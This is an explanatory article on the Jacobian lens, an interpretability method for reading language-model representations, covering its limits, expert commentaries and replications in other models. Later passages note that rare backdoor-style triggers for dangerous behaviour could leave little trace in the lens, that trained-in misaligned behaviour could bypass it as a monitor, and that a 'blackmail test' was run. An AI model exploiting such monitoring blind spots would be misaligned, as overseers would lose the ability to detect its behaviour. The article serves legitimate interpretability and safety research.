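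In some layers, SAE features may represent the concepts better than lens vectors do. The researchers measured how strongly the next feed-forward module (MLP) amplified different directions. It amplified lens vectors up to roughly ten times as much as random directions, but early in the relevant layers it amplified the SAE features with the sharpest peaks even more. The researchers take this as a sign that lens vectors, which each have to correspond to a single token, only approximate the directions the model uses.

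### What the choice of lens vectors builds in

Lens vectors are the directions with the greatest average effect on the model's words, so their success at changing verbal report follows partly from how they are defined. The reasoning swaps avoid much of this problem because they change a concept the model doesn't say and measure the effect on a different word, the answer.

The strong connections between lens vectors and the rest of the network are harder to interpret. In a commentary for Anthropic, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies the moral status of AI systems, argue that vectors selected for their effect on future words should also have large effects inside the model, even if they have little else in common. The researchers accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but want more evidence that these form a single system with shared mechanisms.

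Gurnee and colleagues drew on global workspace theory, which holds that a small amount of information becomes available to many otherwise separate processes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, called for different tests in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked whether information enters the J-space suddenly, as it seems to enter the brain's workspace.

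Gurnee and colleagues responded by mixing the input vectors for two countries in different proportions. In early layers, activations moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply between the two. This part of the test didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where lens readings become meaningful.

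Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts seemed too many for a limited workspace. When Claude read long lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time, with one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 on the list appeared in the lens after Claude had read only the first few. A count of active lens vectors can therefore greatly overstate the number of separate ideas, just as a count of principal components can overstate the number of directions a behaviour needs.

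### What the lens can miss

The lens has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the blackmail test it showed only "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. They collect passages in which a word w would come next, average the activations just before it, and compute

(S + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

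where μ_w is the average for that word, μ the overall average, S the covariance matrix and λ a small ridge penalty. This is a mean difference rescaled by variance, much like a lightly penalised probe. It found concepts of up to four tokens about as reliably as single-token ones, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts. But it sometimes skipped to the answer, like the tuned lens, and its vocabulary has to be chosen in advance.

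The averaging that makes the lens general also hides unusual effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average favours directions whose effects are consistent between contexts and either grow through the layers or persist across tokens. As in other gradient rankings, an effect that occurs only on rare inputs almost disappears in the average, so a trigger for dangerous behaviour could leave little trace in the lens vectors.

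The lens may also be weaker on long-term plans. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens's readings as predictions of a few concepts over short stretches of text. The original Jacobians were computed on 128-token passages, so they can't measure effects more than 127 tokens ahead.

The most serious limitation for safety is that behaviour may bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, with enough training, a misaligned behaviour could become as automatic as continuing a passage in Spanish, and they do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. Refusal might also be automatic in a heavily trained chat model, and the swaps between countries, animals and numbers do not settle whether it is. A low-variance refusal direction could therefore lie outside the J-space and still control whether the model refuses.

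### Results in other models

Nanda and two scholars he supervises in MATS, a research training programme, reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from only 25 passages. A coding agent did much of the work. Nanda thinks the method requires few enough resources to be worth trying on other models. He finds it useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and he would like more data on false positives.

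The three researchers also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the lens's output when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Steering away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. This result is preliminary, since steering can also damage a model in other ways. Still, a vocabulary with more such phrases might let the lens show more of what a model is doing.

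*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests the lens on Minerva-7B, another open model. Interventions along the target direction produced 11 corrections, while random directions and directions for unrelated tokens produced none. The advantage over the logit lens was less certain. The Jacobian lens found slightly more suppressed words at every depth, for example 25 against 21 in the later middle layers. Only the Jacobian lens succeeded in all four cases where the two lenses differed, but four cases are too few for statistical significance.

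The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the results in GPT-2, which is much smaller and older than the large Claude models used in the original experiments. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a J-space that works the same way.
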